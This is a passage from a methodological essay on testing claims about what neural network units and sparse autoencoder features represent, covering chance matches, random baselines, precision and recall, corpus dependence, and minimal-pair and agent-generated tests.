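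The formula assumes that the matches are independent, but often they are not. Without boundary conditions, fragments of a single phrase can fill several places in the list. Newspapers also repeat stock wording, such as "a spokesman for the company". Suppose the 50 matches come from only ten phrases, each supplying five fragments or copies, and nine of the ten are noun phrases. With a base rate of 50%, the probability of at least 45 noun phrases among 50 independent matches is about two in a billion. The probability of at least nine among ten is about 1 in 93, so a researcher who tried a hundred queries would expect to see it about once. Keeping only the best match from each sentence and counting repeated wording once removes most of this problem.

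### Matches that arise by chance

Units can also be on together by coincidence. If one unit is on at 5% of tokens, a search of a million tokens finds it on at 50,000 positions. If three such units are independent of each other, all three are on at about 125:

1,000,000 × 0.05³ = 125

Partial matches are much easier to find, and LSTMVis fills its list even when the best candidates are poor. If a query set had ten independent units, each on 5% of the time, at least five of them would be on together at about 64 positions in a million tokens, and at least six at about three. The 50 best matches would therefore share five or more units with the query even if the activations were pure noise.

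Real units are rarely independent. Suppose that when the first of three units is on, the second is on half the time, and when both are on, the third is on half the time. All three are then on at 12,500 positions, a hundred times as many as under independence. If the three always switch on together, they are all on at the same 50,000 positions, and the second and third add no information beyond the first. Units that tend to exclude each other are on together less often than independent units would be. The number of units in a query set is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a match, since twelve units that rise and fall together provide about as much evidence as one.

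The evidence is even weaker when a unit stays active across consecutive tokens. If it stays on for five tokens at a time, its 50,000 positions amount to only 10,000 separate occasions.

The recorded activations show directly how often the units coincide, so a researcher doesn't have to assume anything about their correlation. To find out how well the units would line up with noun phrases by chance, the researcher can shift all the noun-phrase labels along the text by a random number of tokens and count again. This keeps the correlations between units, their persistence and the number of noun phrases, and breaks only the link between the units and the labels. After B such shifts, the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the results into a p-value, the probability of doing this well if there were no link:

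p = (1 + number of shifts that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

With 20 shifts, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.0099.

### What to compare an overlap with

Jaccard similarity needs a baseline too, because it depends on how often the units are on. Two unrelated units that are each on at a fraction f of tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of roughly f / (2 − f). That is 0.026 if f is 5% and 0.33 if f is 50%, so a value of 0.2 would be well above chance in the first case and below chance in the second.

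*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), a study of a compressed kind of SAE, shows how much a baseline can change the conclusion. In the smallest version tested on one small language model, each feature could write to only 7 of a layer's 512 coordinates. To see whether this SAE had learned different features from ordinary ones, Mendoza-Smith compared the sets of tokens at which features were on. A feature counted as new if its Jaccard similarity with every feature of the ordinary SAEs was below 0.1, and 85% of the features met this criterion.

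A feature that is active on few tokens has a low Jaccard similarity with almost every other feature. Mendoza-Smith therefore drew 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each the same size as the feature's own set. Of these random sets, 97% counted as new, compared with 85% of the compressed SAE's features, so those features overlapped with ordinary ones more than chance would predict. A second baseline compared two ordinary SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, and 68% of the features in one had no counterpart in the other. The compressed design could therefore account for only about 17 of the 85 percentage points. When each feature could write to 200 coordinates, 60% of features were new, compared with 100% of the random sets. That 60% was slightly lower than the share between two ordinary SAEs.

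A useful baseline for a search is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because a standard analysis of brain scans did not correct for the number of brain locations tested. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted each word's part of speech from the layers of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Random copies can do well at this task because each word enters the network as its own vector, and random layers preserve much of the information about which word it was.

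A search could succeed even on a random network by returning phrases that begin with the same word as the query. If the top 50 matches from the random network and the trained network each contained 45 noun phrases, the trained network's matches would be no evidence that it had learned about noun phrases.

Even random features can seem to have clear meanings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7 on an explain-and-score test in which guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers instead kept the weights that write each feature back into the layer close to their random starting values, the average score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They point out that among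 tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a recognisable concept by chance.

A single baseline may not reveal that a score is unreliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses annotated images to compare trained SAEs with random activations and with an untrained SAE. One score, CKNNA, dropped with random activations, as it should, but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The score would have looked trustworthy if random activations had been the only baseline.

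### Precision and recall

Suppose the units follow the query's pattern in 500 spans, 450 of those spans are noun phrases, and the corpus contains 10,000 noun phrases. Two fractions describe how well the units and the property fit:

precision = 450 / 500 = 0.9

recall = 450 / 10,000 = 0.045

Precision is the share of the units' spans that are noun phrases, and recall is the share of noun phrases in which the units are on. The F₁ score combines the two. Intersection over union is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of spans:

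F₁ = (2 × 450) / (500 + 10,000) = 0.086

intersection over union = 450 / (500 + 10,000 − 450) = 0.045

A top-50 list tells us only about precision. The search returns spans where the units are active, so it misses the 9,550 noun phrases where they are inactive. Even if all 50 spans were noun phrases, they would make up just 0.5% of the noun phrases in the corpus.

Low recall often means the proposed property is too broad. Suppose the corpus contains 480 noun phrases that begin with "a" and describe a person, and the units are on in 430 of them.

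| Proposed property | Precision | Recall | F₁ | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Noun phrase that begins with "a" and describes a person | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

A researcher who looked only at the matches would slightly prefer the broader description, although the narrower one is far better at predicting when the units are on.

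Recall can also be low because other units cover the remaining cases. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example using rules that combine thresholds on several units. Of 7,203 images, 4,000 have a visual feature. One rule picks out 2,900 of these and 31 images without the feature, for a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 72.5%. Another picks out the other 1,100 and 221 images without the feature, for a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 27.5%. Together they find all 4,000, with a precision of about 94%. Someone who had found only the second rule might wrongly conclude that the network misses most cases of the feature.

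High precision for one property does not predict recall for another. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study of such rules, the choice of feature changed precision on test data by less than 1% but changed recall by up to 27 percentage points. The choice of network and its training also had a large effect on recall but little effect on precision.

Researchers use the names "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways. The definitions above treat the units as a detector of noun phrases. If the description is instead treated as a prediction of when the units are on, the two names swap. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses "recall" for what is called precision here. A later paper by the same three people, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), uses the names as they are used here.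 Recall is also called sensitivity, as in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). F₁ and intersection over union are the same under either convention.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL, an earlier language model. It treated each description as a prediction of when the unit would be on. For the 0.6% of units whose descriptions GPT-4's own assessment rated best, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. The unit was on in 64% of the cases where its description applied, and the description applied in only half of the cases where the unit was on. A list of top matches could have hidden both shortcomings.

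All of these scores are estimates from a limited amount of text. Yan and colleagues show that, in a random sample, an estimated precision or recall will be within the following distance of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For precision, n is the number of spans in which the units are on, and for recall it is the number of noun phrases. With δ = 0.05, the margin for precision is 0.19 if n is 50 and 0.06 if n is 500. A researcher who picks the best of m candidate properties has to replace δ with δ/m, so with 1,000 candidates, the margin for 500 spans grows from 0.06 to 0.10. The formula doesn't apply to the top 50 matches, because they are the strongest cases and not a random sample. The researcher would have to sample at random from all the spans in which the units follow the pattern.

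### Testing the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 scores for how well a proposed meaning fits a unit, using a common framework called NeuronEval. Each evaluation starts with two lists that have one entry per input, which can be a token, a passage or an image. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other contains labels for whether the proposed property is present. A score is a number calculated from the two lists. Evaluations that look very different fit this framework. For example, asking people whether a description fits a unit's top-activating inputs measures only precision, as the term is used here.

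A small example shows the problem. A network is shown pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and one of its units is active only for the first three. The correct description of the unit is "pet".

| Description | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

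If a unit responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on precision even though it is too general, and "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on recall even though they are too specific. The correct description, "pet", has the highest intersection over union.

The paper turns this example into two tests. The Missing Labels test starts with correct labels and randomly deletes about half of the positive ones, to imitate a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels test randomly adds positive labels until their number roughly doubles, to imitate one that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The researchers ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units whose activations matched a property perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test. The table gives the results for the real units.

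| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| F₁ | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Cosine similarity between the two lists also passed, as did AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across a range of cut-offs. Most of the scores that failed did so because they handle rare properties badly. Accuracy, for instance, is the share of inputs on which the unit and the labels agree. If a unit is on at 0.05% of tokens and the labels match it perfectly, doubling the number of tokens labelled as having the property lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%.

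Correlation passed with a random sample of inputs but failed when half the sample was top-activating inputs. Oversampling those inputs brings the score closer to precision, so it fails to detect descriptions that are too general. Explain-and-score tests that use equal numbers of active and random passages run a similar risk.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also checked how well each score identified the right description for units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0. F₁ and intersection over union tied at 0.81 because they always rank descriptions in the same order. Precision, as defined here, reached only 0.67.

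Correlation probably did better than F₁ because it uses the size of each activation, while F₁ needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit. This is a reason to search for matches with on/off patterns but include magnitudes when testing a proposed meaning. For a set of units, the researcher could correlate the number of units on at each token with the noun-phrase labels.

### What would count against the hypothesis

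A low p-value shows that the units and noun phrases are linked, but another property could produce the same link. Suppose a researcher counts how often a set of units is on in four kinds of span.

| | Begins with "a" or "the" | Begins with another word |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 4,800 of 6,000 (80%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |
| Not a noun phrase | 468 of 600 (78%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |

Noun phrases make up 90% of the spans in which the units are on, but the units respond mainly to an opening "a" or "the". A list of matches can't show this, because nearly all the matches are noun phrases that begin with one of those words, and both explanations predict that the units will be on in those. The evidence comes from spans where the explanations disagree. The units are on almost as often in spans that begin with "a" or "the" but aren't noun phrases, and they are hardly ever on in noun phrases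 that begin with another word.

Sometimes no available text can distinguish between the rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers then report all the explanations that fit. Yan and colleagues build such a list by repeatedly resampling the inputs and identifying the best description each time, then assembling a set of candidates with a guaranteed probability of including the right one.

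If the units represent noun phrases in general, a query such as "three ships" should select many of the same units as "a little prince". The researcher can also search for a different kind of phrase, such as "had been waiting". If that search also returns mostly noun phrases, the ranking or the corpus favours noun phrases whatever the query. Another check is to repeat the original search with 100 random sets of units, each the same size as the real set and made up of units that are on about as often. If 30 of these sets return at least as many noun phrases as the real one, the formula given earlier yields p = 31/101, or about 0.31, and there is no reason to single out the original units.

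Every setting the researcher tries is another chance to find a good list by luck. Ten thresholds, four combinations of boundary conditions and five candidate properties make 200 possible tests. Even if none of the properties were related to the units, about ten tests would give a p-value below 0.05 on average. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 200, which lowers the cut-off to 0.00025. The researcher would need at least 3,999 random shifts of the labels to get a p-value that small.

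It is easier to explore one part of the corpus freely, fix the property and all the settings, and run a single test on the rest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* likewise advises testing a description on different data from those used to write it. Before the final test, the researcher could commit to rejecting the noun-phrase hypothesis if any of the following holds:

- Noun phrases are no more common among the distinct matches than among comparable spans.
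- Random sets of units of the same size do about as well.
- Among spans that begin with the same word, the units are on no more often in noun phrases than in other spans.
- A rival property, chosen in advance, has a clearly higher F₁ score.

Even if a hypothesis passes all four, the network may not use these units when it makes predictions. Only an intervention can test whether it does.

The Dead Salmons paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. An LSTMVis user looking for ideas can therefore change the threshold as often as they like, as long as they don't test a hypothesis on the same text that suggested it.

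## Does the answer change with the corpus that is searched?

Testing a hypothesis on a held-out part of the corpus guards against chance findings, but not against peculiarities of the corpus as a whole. Units that seem to track noun phrases in newspaper articles might do something else in novels or source code. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a unit's apparent meaning can change from one corpus to another.

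They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the last layer's vector at the marker BERT places at the start of its input. This vector is often used as a summary of the whole sentence. They then ranked the sentences in each corpus by the activation of one unit at a time.

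For unit 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of a particular song. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have described the unit confidently, but the description would have failed on the other two corpora.

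### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen units and for 33 random directions. A random direction is a sum of all 768 units with random weights, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything. They also collected 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators checked each set for a property that at least three sentences shared. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

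| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a unit | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Annotators found patterns much more often in top-activating sentences than in random ones, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for units, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a unit is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. The samples are small, and standard 95% intervals for how often a pattern was found run from about 61% to 91% for units, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. Units and random directions could therefore still differ moderately.

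Across the four corpora, each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns, even after the researchers merged descriptions that meant the same thing.

### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the corpora cover very different parts of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy from its vector alone. Each corpus therefore occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and the top ten sentences come from the part of that region that lies furthest in the unit's direction. When the researchers compared the corpora in pairs, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every sentence in one top ten activated the unit more strongly than every sentence in the other. The two lists of sentences don't show this difference, because every corpus has a top ten, however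 weakly its sentences activate the unit.

Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be close neighbours, which will have something in common even if the direction means nothing. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). The difference supports this explanation, but both scores are too low to show that closeness accounts for most of the patterns.

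A few unusual sentences also appeared often. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the furthest 1% or 10% of sentences.

The remaining cause is that the annotators differed. The six of them found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so whether a list seemed meaningful depended partly on who read it.

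Some relationships did hold in every corpus. The researchers divided each corpus into five bands by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. By chance, this would happen in a single corpus for one in 60 pairs of unit and word. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9% in all four, far more than chance would produce across four corpora. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

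In the same data, a word sometimes became steadily more common as the activation rose in one corpus but steadily rarer in another. For most pairs of corpora, such reversals made up 13–20% of the steady changes found in both, but for the two corpora taken from Wikipedia they made up only about 2%.

### Does the illusion affect groups of units?

These experiments used one summary vector per sentence from BERT's final layer, and ranked sentences along one direction at a time. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same thing happens there. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test vectors for individual words, or searches that require several units to be active at the same time.

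The choice of corpus should affect the results of any search, since a search can only return text that the corpus contains. When people judge a list of results by eye, their tendency to see patterns should also matter, although annotations reduce this problem.

The effect of closeness is harder to predict. On/off matching gives no extra weight to extreme activations, so a few outlying sentences should dominate the results less. A query with several units is also harder to match. If unit 221 were one of 12 units in a query set taken from a question about a song, a sentence that began with a date would need to switch on many of the other 11 to rank highly.

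Spans that share many units with the query probably have similar activation vectors overall. The LSTMVis tie-break strengthens this tendency because it counts extra units across the whole layer. The matches may then resemble the query in topic and wording for reasons unrelated to the chosen units. A researcher who has narrowed the query set to a few units can check this by searching with random subsets of the original set. If those subsets return equally coherent matches, the coherence is not evidence about the chosen units.

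### New corpora and new draws

More recently, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the scores from explain-and-score tests of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features depend on the choice of text. The study used features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, a large mixed collection that also supplied the SAEs' training text; C4, a collection of cleaned web pages; Wikipedia; and source code from GitHub. For each feature and corpus, the description was based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly, up to ten.

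A separate experiment used only the Pile and varied the random selection of passages. Each of the five selections contained ten of the 100 passages that activated the feature most strongly.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one corpus or draw to another. An ICC near 1 means features largely keep their scores, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero.

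| Score | New corpus, Pythia | New corpus, Apertus | New draw, Pythia | New draw, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are also the ones that fit its description. All 16 values are poor. When the researchers instead reworded the descriptions and kept the passages fixed, the ICC for simulation and detection was between 0.82 and 0.93. The problem is not visible in average scores. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

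The researchers also compared lists of the ten best-scoring features from different corpora, dividing each pair's Jaccard similarity by the value expected by chance. For simulation scores, the average ratio was 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the lists agreed no better than random ones. For detection scores, the ratios were much higher, at 4.3 on Pythia and 9.2 on Apertus.

The paper's text gives 0.68 as the ratio between the Pile and C4 on both models, but a single pair of lists cannot produce that figure. With about 190 features to choose from, two lists of ten have a ratio of 0 if they share no features and about 1.9 if they share one. The 0.68 figure is evidently an average over all pairs of corpora. The paper also reports that the ICC remained poor between the Pile and C4.

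A feature's score may legitimately change between corpora. A feature for comments in source code has little to respond to in an encyclopedia, so its score should differ between GitHub and Wikipedia. A change between draws can only come from the selection of passages or from the scoring, because the feature, the corpus and the pool of 100 passages all stay the same. The comparison between the Pile and C4 falls between these two cases. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that both are general web text, so specialised features cannot explain the disagreement. That is slightly too strong, because the Pile also contains books and code.

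The results for draws also need some caution, because something about each draw, perhaps a shared random seed, probably affected all the features at once, which would lower the ICC. Pythia's average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and Apertus's were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. With at least 150 features per draw, chance should move an average by only a few hundredths, and it is unlikely to make two different models' averages rise and fall together. But a shift that moved every feature equally would leave their ranking unchanged, and the rankings were also unstable. The ten best features for simulation overlapped between draws at 0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus.

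For someone reading a list of matches, it matters whether a different draw changes the proposed meaning or only its score. For one Pythia feature, the draw mainly affected the score. All five draws produced almost the same description, about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

The proposed meaning of a feature could also change with the corpus. The description of one Apertus feature was about titles and headings on the Pile, passive sentences with "by" on Wikipedia, and assembly-language comments on GitHub. This looks like the case of unit 221. For a Pythia feature, the description was about bacteria and infection on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia, and computer viruses on GitHub, and the feature's simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the feature probably covers a broad concept of viruses or infection. Medical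 text alone would not have led them to this conclusion, so searching a second corpus can improve a hypothesis as well as undermine it.

### What should the corpus represent?

A corpus can represent only a particular body of text, and the right one depends on the claim. The network's training data suits questions about what the network learned, because that text shaped its units. But the network may have memorised some passages, and a unit that recognises those passages could be mistaken for one that recognises what they have in common. Held-out text of the same kind avoids this problem, so it is better suited to a claim such as "these units represent noun phrases in news articles".

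If the claim is about how a model behaves in practice, the corpus should resemble the text the model processes in use, which for a chat model means conversations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues took their example passages for Claude's features from two public datasets, the Pile and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's own training data. They warn that these passages may not clearly show what a feature does if it is specific to the dialogues used to fine-tune Claude. A search of web pages could miss such a feature or lead researchers to misinterpret it.

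Strobelt and colleagues also wanted users of LSTMVis to see how task and domain alter the patterns. One intended group of users was specialists, such as bioinformaticians, who train known kinds of network on their own data. For these users, the relevant corpus is text from their own field.

If a corpus mixes several kinds of text, the result still depends on their proportions. Suppose a set of units is on in 40% of noun phrases and 40% of code comments, and nowhere else. In a corpus with 10,000 noun phrases and no code, every span where the units are on is a noun phrase. In a corpus with 5,000 noun phrases and 5,000 code comments, only half are, even though the units behave identically in both. A single pooled figure therefore partly measures the mixture. Reporting how often the units are on in each kind of text avoids this problem.

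### Rare properties, duplicates and corpus size

If a property occurs once in every 100,000 tokens, a million-token corpus contains about ten examples. Even if the units track the property perfectly, at least 40 of the top 50 distinct matches must be something else. A corpus needs about 300,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example, and about five million to contain 50.

The choice of corpus can also affect which features researchers can study. Of the 258 Pythia features active at least once in the sample from the Pile, only 215 were active in the sample from Wikipedia, and 190 were active in all four corpora. If van der Ben and colleagues had required ten activating passages in every corpus, 121 would have remained.

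A researcher can add text known to be rich in the property to the corpus. This helps estimate recall but inflates precision, because the property is now more common than in ordinary text. The recall estimate may also be biased if the researcher found the extra text with a keyword search, which misses examples that don't contain the keyword.

Duplicated passages can make a result seem to replicate when it has not. A licence notice or news-agency story may appear on hundreds of websites, and so in both halves of a corpus or in two corpora with different names. Researchers should remove duplicates before dividing up the text, and keep each document within a single part. The lists of top sentences for different units can also overlap. In the Quora corpus, the top-ten lists for BERT's 768 units had 7,680 places but contained 4,551 different sentences.

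Krojer and colleagues tested how corpus size affects LatentLens, their tool for describing image patches. On average, 58% of patches had a fitting description when the tool searched 0.1% of the stored word vectors, 67% with 1%, 73% with 10%, and 72% with all of them. They suggest that a smaller store mainly makes the descriptions less specific. To save memory, they also kept at most 20 vectors for each token in the model's vocabulary, which also stops common words from crowding out rare ones.

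LatentLens compares single tokens, and Krojer and colleagues note that their choice of captions may have influenced the results. Matching an on/off pattern across several tokens probably needs more text, since each extra token and boundary condition rules out more spans.

A larger corpus also produces better matches by chance. In the earlier example of ten independent units, the 50 best chance matches in a million tokens shared at least five units with the query. In 100 million tokens, about 275 positions would share at least six, so the top 50 would all do so. The list from the larger corpus may therefore look more coherent even if the units represent nothing. Comparisons between corpora should use samples of equal size.

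### Repeating a search

The following procedure separates differences between corpora from ordinary sampling noise:

1. Decide which kinds of text the claim covers, and choose at least two sources. Include text from the model's actual use if the claim is about that use.
2. Remove duplicates across all the sources. Divide each source by document into two or more parts with the same number of tokens.
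3. Keep the query set, threshold and boundary conditions from the original search. Selecting new units in each corpus would test a different hypothesis each time.
4. Run the search on every part. Besides the top matches, draw a random sample from several levels of overlap.
5. Mix these spans with comparison spans of the same length and with matches for random sets of units. Ask two people to label them without knowing which is which.
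6. Calculate precision for each part, giving each level of overlap its proper weight, and recall where annotations allow it. Compare the parts of one source with each other before comparing sources.

The strongest matches may show only one of the things that activate the units, so it is important to sample at several activation levels. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that a feature's description depends largely on which kind of activating input appears among the top examples. To avoid this problem, *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and takes five from each. Templeton and colleagues also sampled at several levels between zero and the maximum.

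Suppose the researcher labels 100 randomly sampled spans from each part and obtains these percentages of noun phrases:

| Source | Part 1 | Part 2 | Comparison spans, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 84% | 40% |
| Novels | 81% | 86% | 42% |
| Code comments | 39% | 45% | 37% |

The two parts of each source differ by four to six percentage points, which is about what chance would produce with 100 spans. News and novels differ by no more than that, so there is no sign that the units behave differently in them. The drop of about 40 points for code comments is far too large to be chance. It rules out the claim that the units pick out noun phrases in any English text, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about ordinary prose.

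The researcher should then look at the spans in code comments that activate the units. If they have something in common with noun phrases in prose, a broader description may fit both, as with the feature for infections and computer viruses. The researcher can test that description on another part of each source.

If almost no spans in a new corpus activate the units, even though its annotations mark many noun phrases, the units do not represent noun phrases in that kind of text. If the annotations mark few noun phrases, the corpus cannot test the claim. When no available corpus contains the necessary examples, someone has to write them.

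Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers who score many features or sets of units at once repeat the whole evaluation on several random draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between lists of the best-scoring features is less than twice the chance level. A researcher with only one set of units cannot calculate an ICC, because there is no variation between sets to measure. They have to rely instead on how closely the parts of the same source agree.

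## When does a hypothesis need newly written inputs or interventions?

A researcher needs new inputs when the corpus lacks text for which two explanations of the units predict different activations. Testing a claim about what the network does with those activations requires an intervention, which changes them while the network runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a description backed only by selected activating examples as weakly supported. They ask for difficult counterexamples before calling the support strong, and for interventions before accepting a claim about the network's mechanism.

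### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that are as alike as possible except for the proposed property. "They want the record" and "They want to record" end in the same word, but only the first ends in a noun phrase. If a set of units is on at "record" in the first sentence and off in the second, the word itself cannot be the cause of the difference.

The preceding word could still explain the difference, because "record" follows "the" in one sentence and "to" in the other. Another pair, "They want her record" and "They want her to record", rules out "the" as an explanation. No single pair can isolate the grammar completely, because two texts with identical wording produce identical activations. The researcher therefore needs many pairs in which the wording changes in different ways. In a network that processes text from left to right, the wording must also differ at or before the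 token where the researcher reads the activations.

To test the query set from "a little prince", the researcher would keep the set fixed and count how many of its units are on at the shared word in each sentence. If the property made no difference, either sentence in a pair would be equally likely to have the higher count. The noun phrase would then have the higher count in at least 15 of 20 independent pairs only about 2% of the time.

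### Agents that write their own tests

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model run such tests in a loop. The language model reads ten passages that strongly activate an SAE feature and proposes four rival descriptions. For each description, it writes text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the network and examines the activations. It then accepts, rejects or revises the description, or tries different text.

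Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English contractions that end in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature was active for Python, C++ and Java locks, which stop two processes from using the same data at once, but not for a sentence about a door lock.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. A language model wrote new sentences from each description, and a sentence succeeded if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation in the original ten passages. Averaged over models and layers, 59% of the sentences based on SAGE's descriptions succeeded, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The two sets of descriptions differed much less when a model used them to predict activations in existing passages, where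 the average correlation with the true values was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia.

Testing a feature only on sentences that fit its description cannot reveal that the description is too narrow. For example, pictures of dogs could not reveal that "dog" was too narrow a description of the unit that responds to pets. The tests with "won't" and "don't" settled which of the two descriptions was right because each predicted a different result.

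Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, include both kinds of test in the score for their agent, DAFI. A language model writes some prompts that fit a description and others, on closely related subjects, that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of prompts in the first group that activate the feature and the share in the second group that do not. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's descriptions scored 91.4% and SAGE's scored 78.3%. This comparison favors DAFI because it revises its descriptions using the same kind of score.

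DAFI can also look for triggers without a corpus. It places each of the model's 255,994 ordinary tokens in a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records the feature's activation. For one feature, the strongest token across six templates was "endforeach", a PHP keyword that appeared in none of the examples available from Neuronpedia. For another, most of Neuronpedia's 45 examples highlighted "the", but in the templates the feature also activated on Italian words for "in the", such as "nella", and on related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Liu and colleagues note that the underlying corpus may still contain these tokens even though the stored examples do not.

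Descriptions that started from single-token tests reached a final score of 88.5%, close to the 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. The tests processed about an eighth as many tokens as a corpus scan for one feature, but nearly twice as many for a hundred features, because a single scan covers all of them.

Testing tokens on their own can miss a feature. One feature stayed at zero for every token in the vocabulary when the token stood alone, but 39 tokens, including "soundness" and "flawless", activated it when they followed "Despite". Units that track phrases probably need context too. For "a little prince", a researcher could keep "a little" fixed, vary the last word, and count how many units in the query set stay active.

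### Generating text from an activation

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, replace the search with a text generator. They give a language model a direction v in the activation space and train it to write text whose activations point the same way. The score for a text x is its highest cosine similarity to v at any token t:

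s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original network's activation vector at token t, so anyone can check a generated text by running the network on it.

In a test of the method on 512 SAE features of Qwen3.6-27B, the generated text activated 89% of them with eight attempts per feature. For about 30%, it produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

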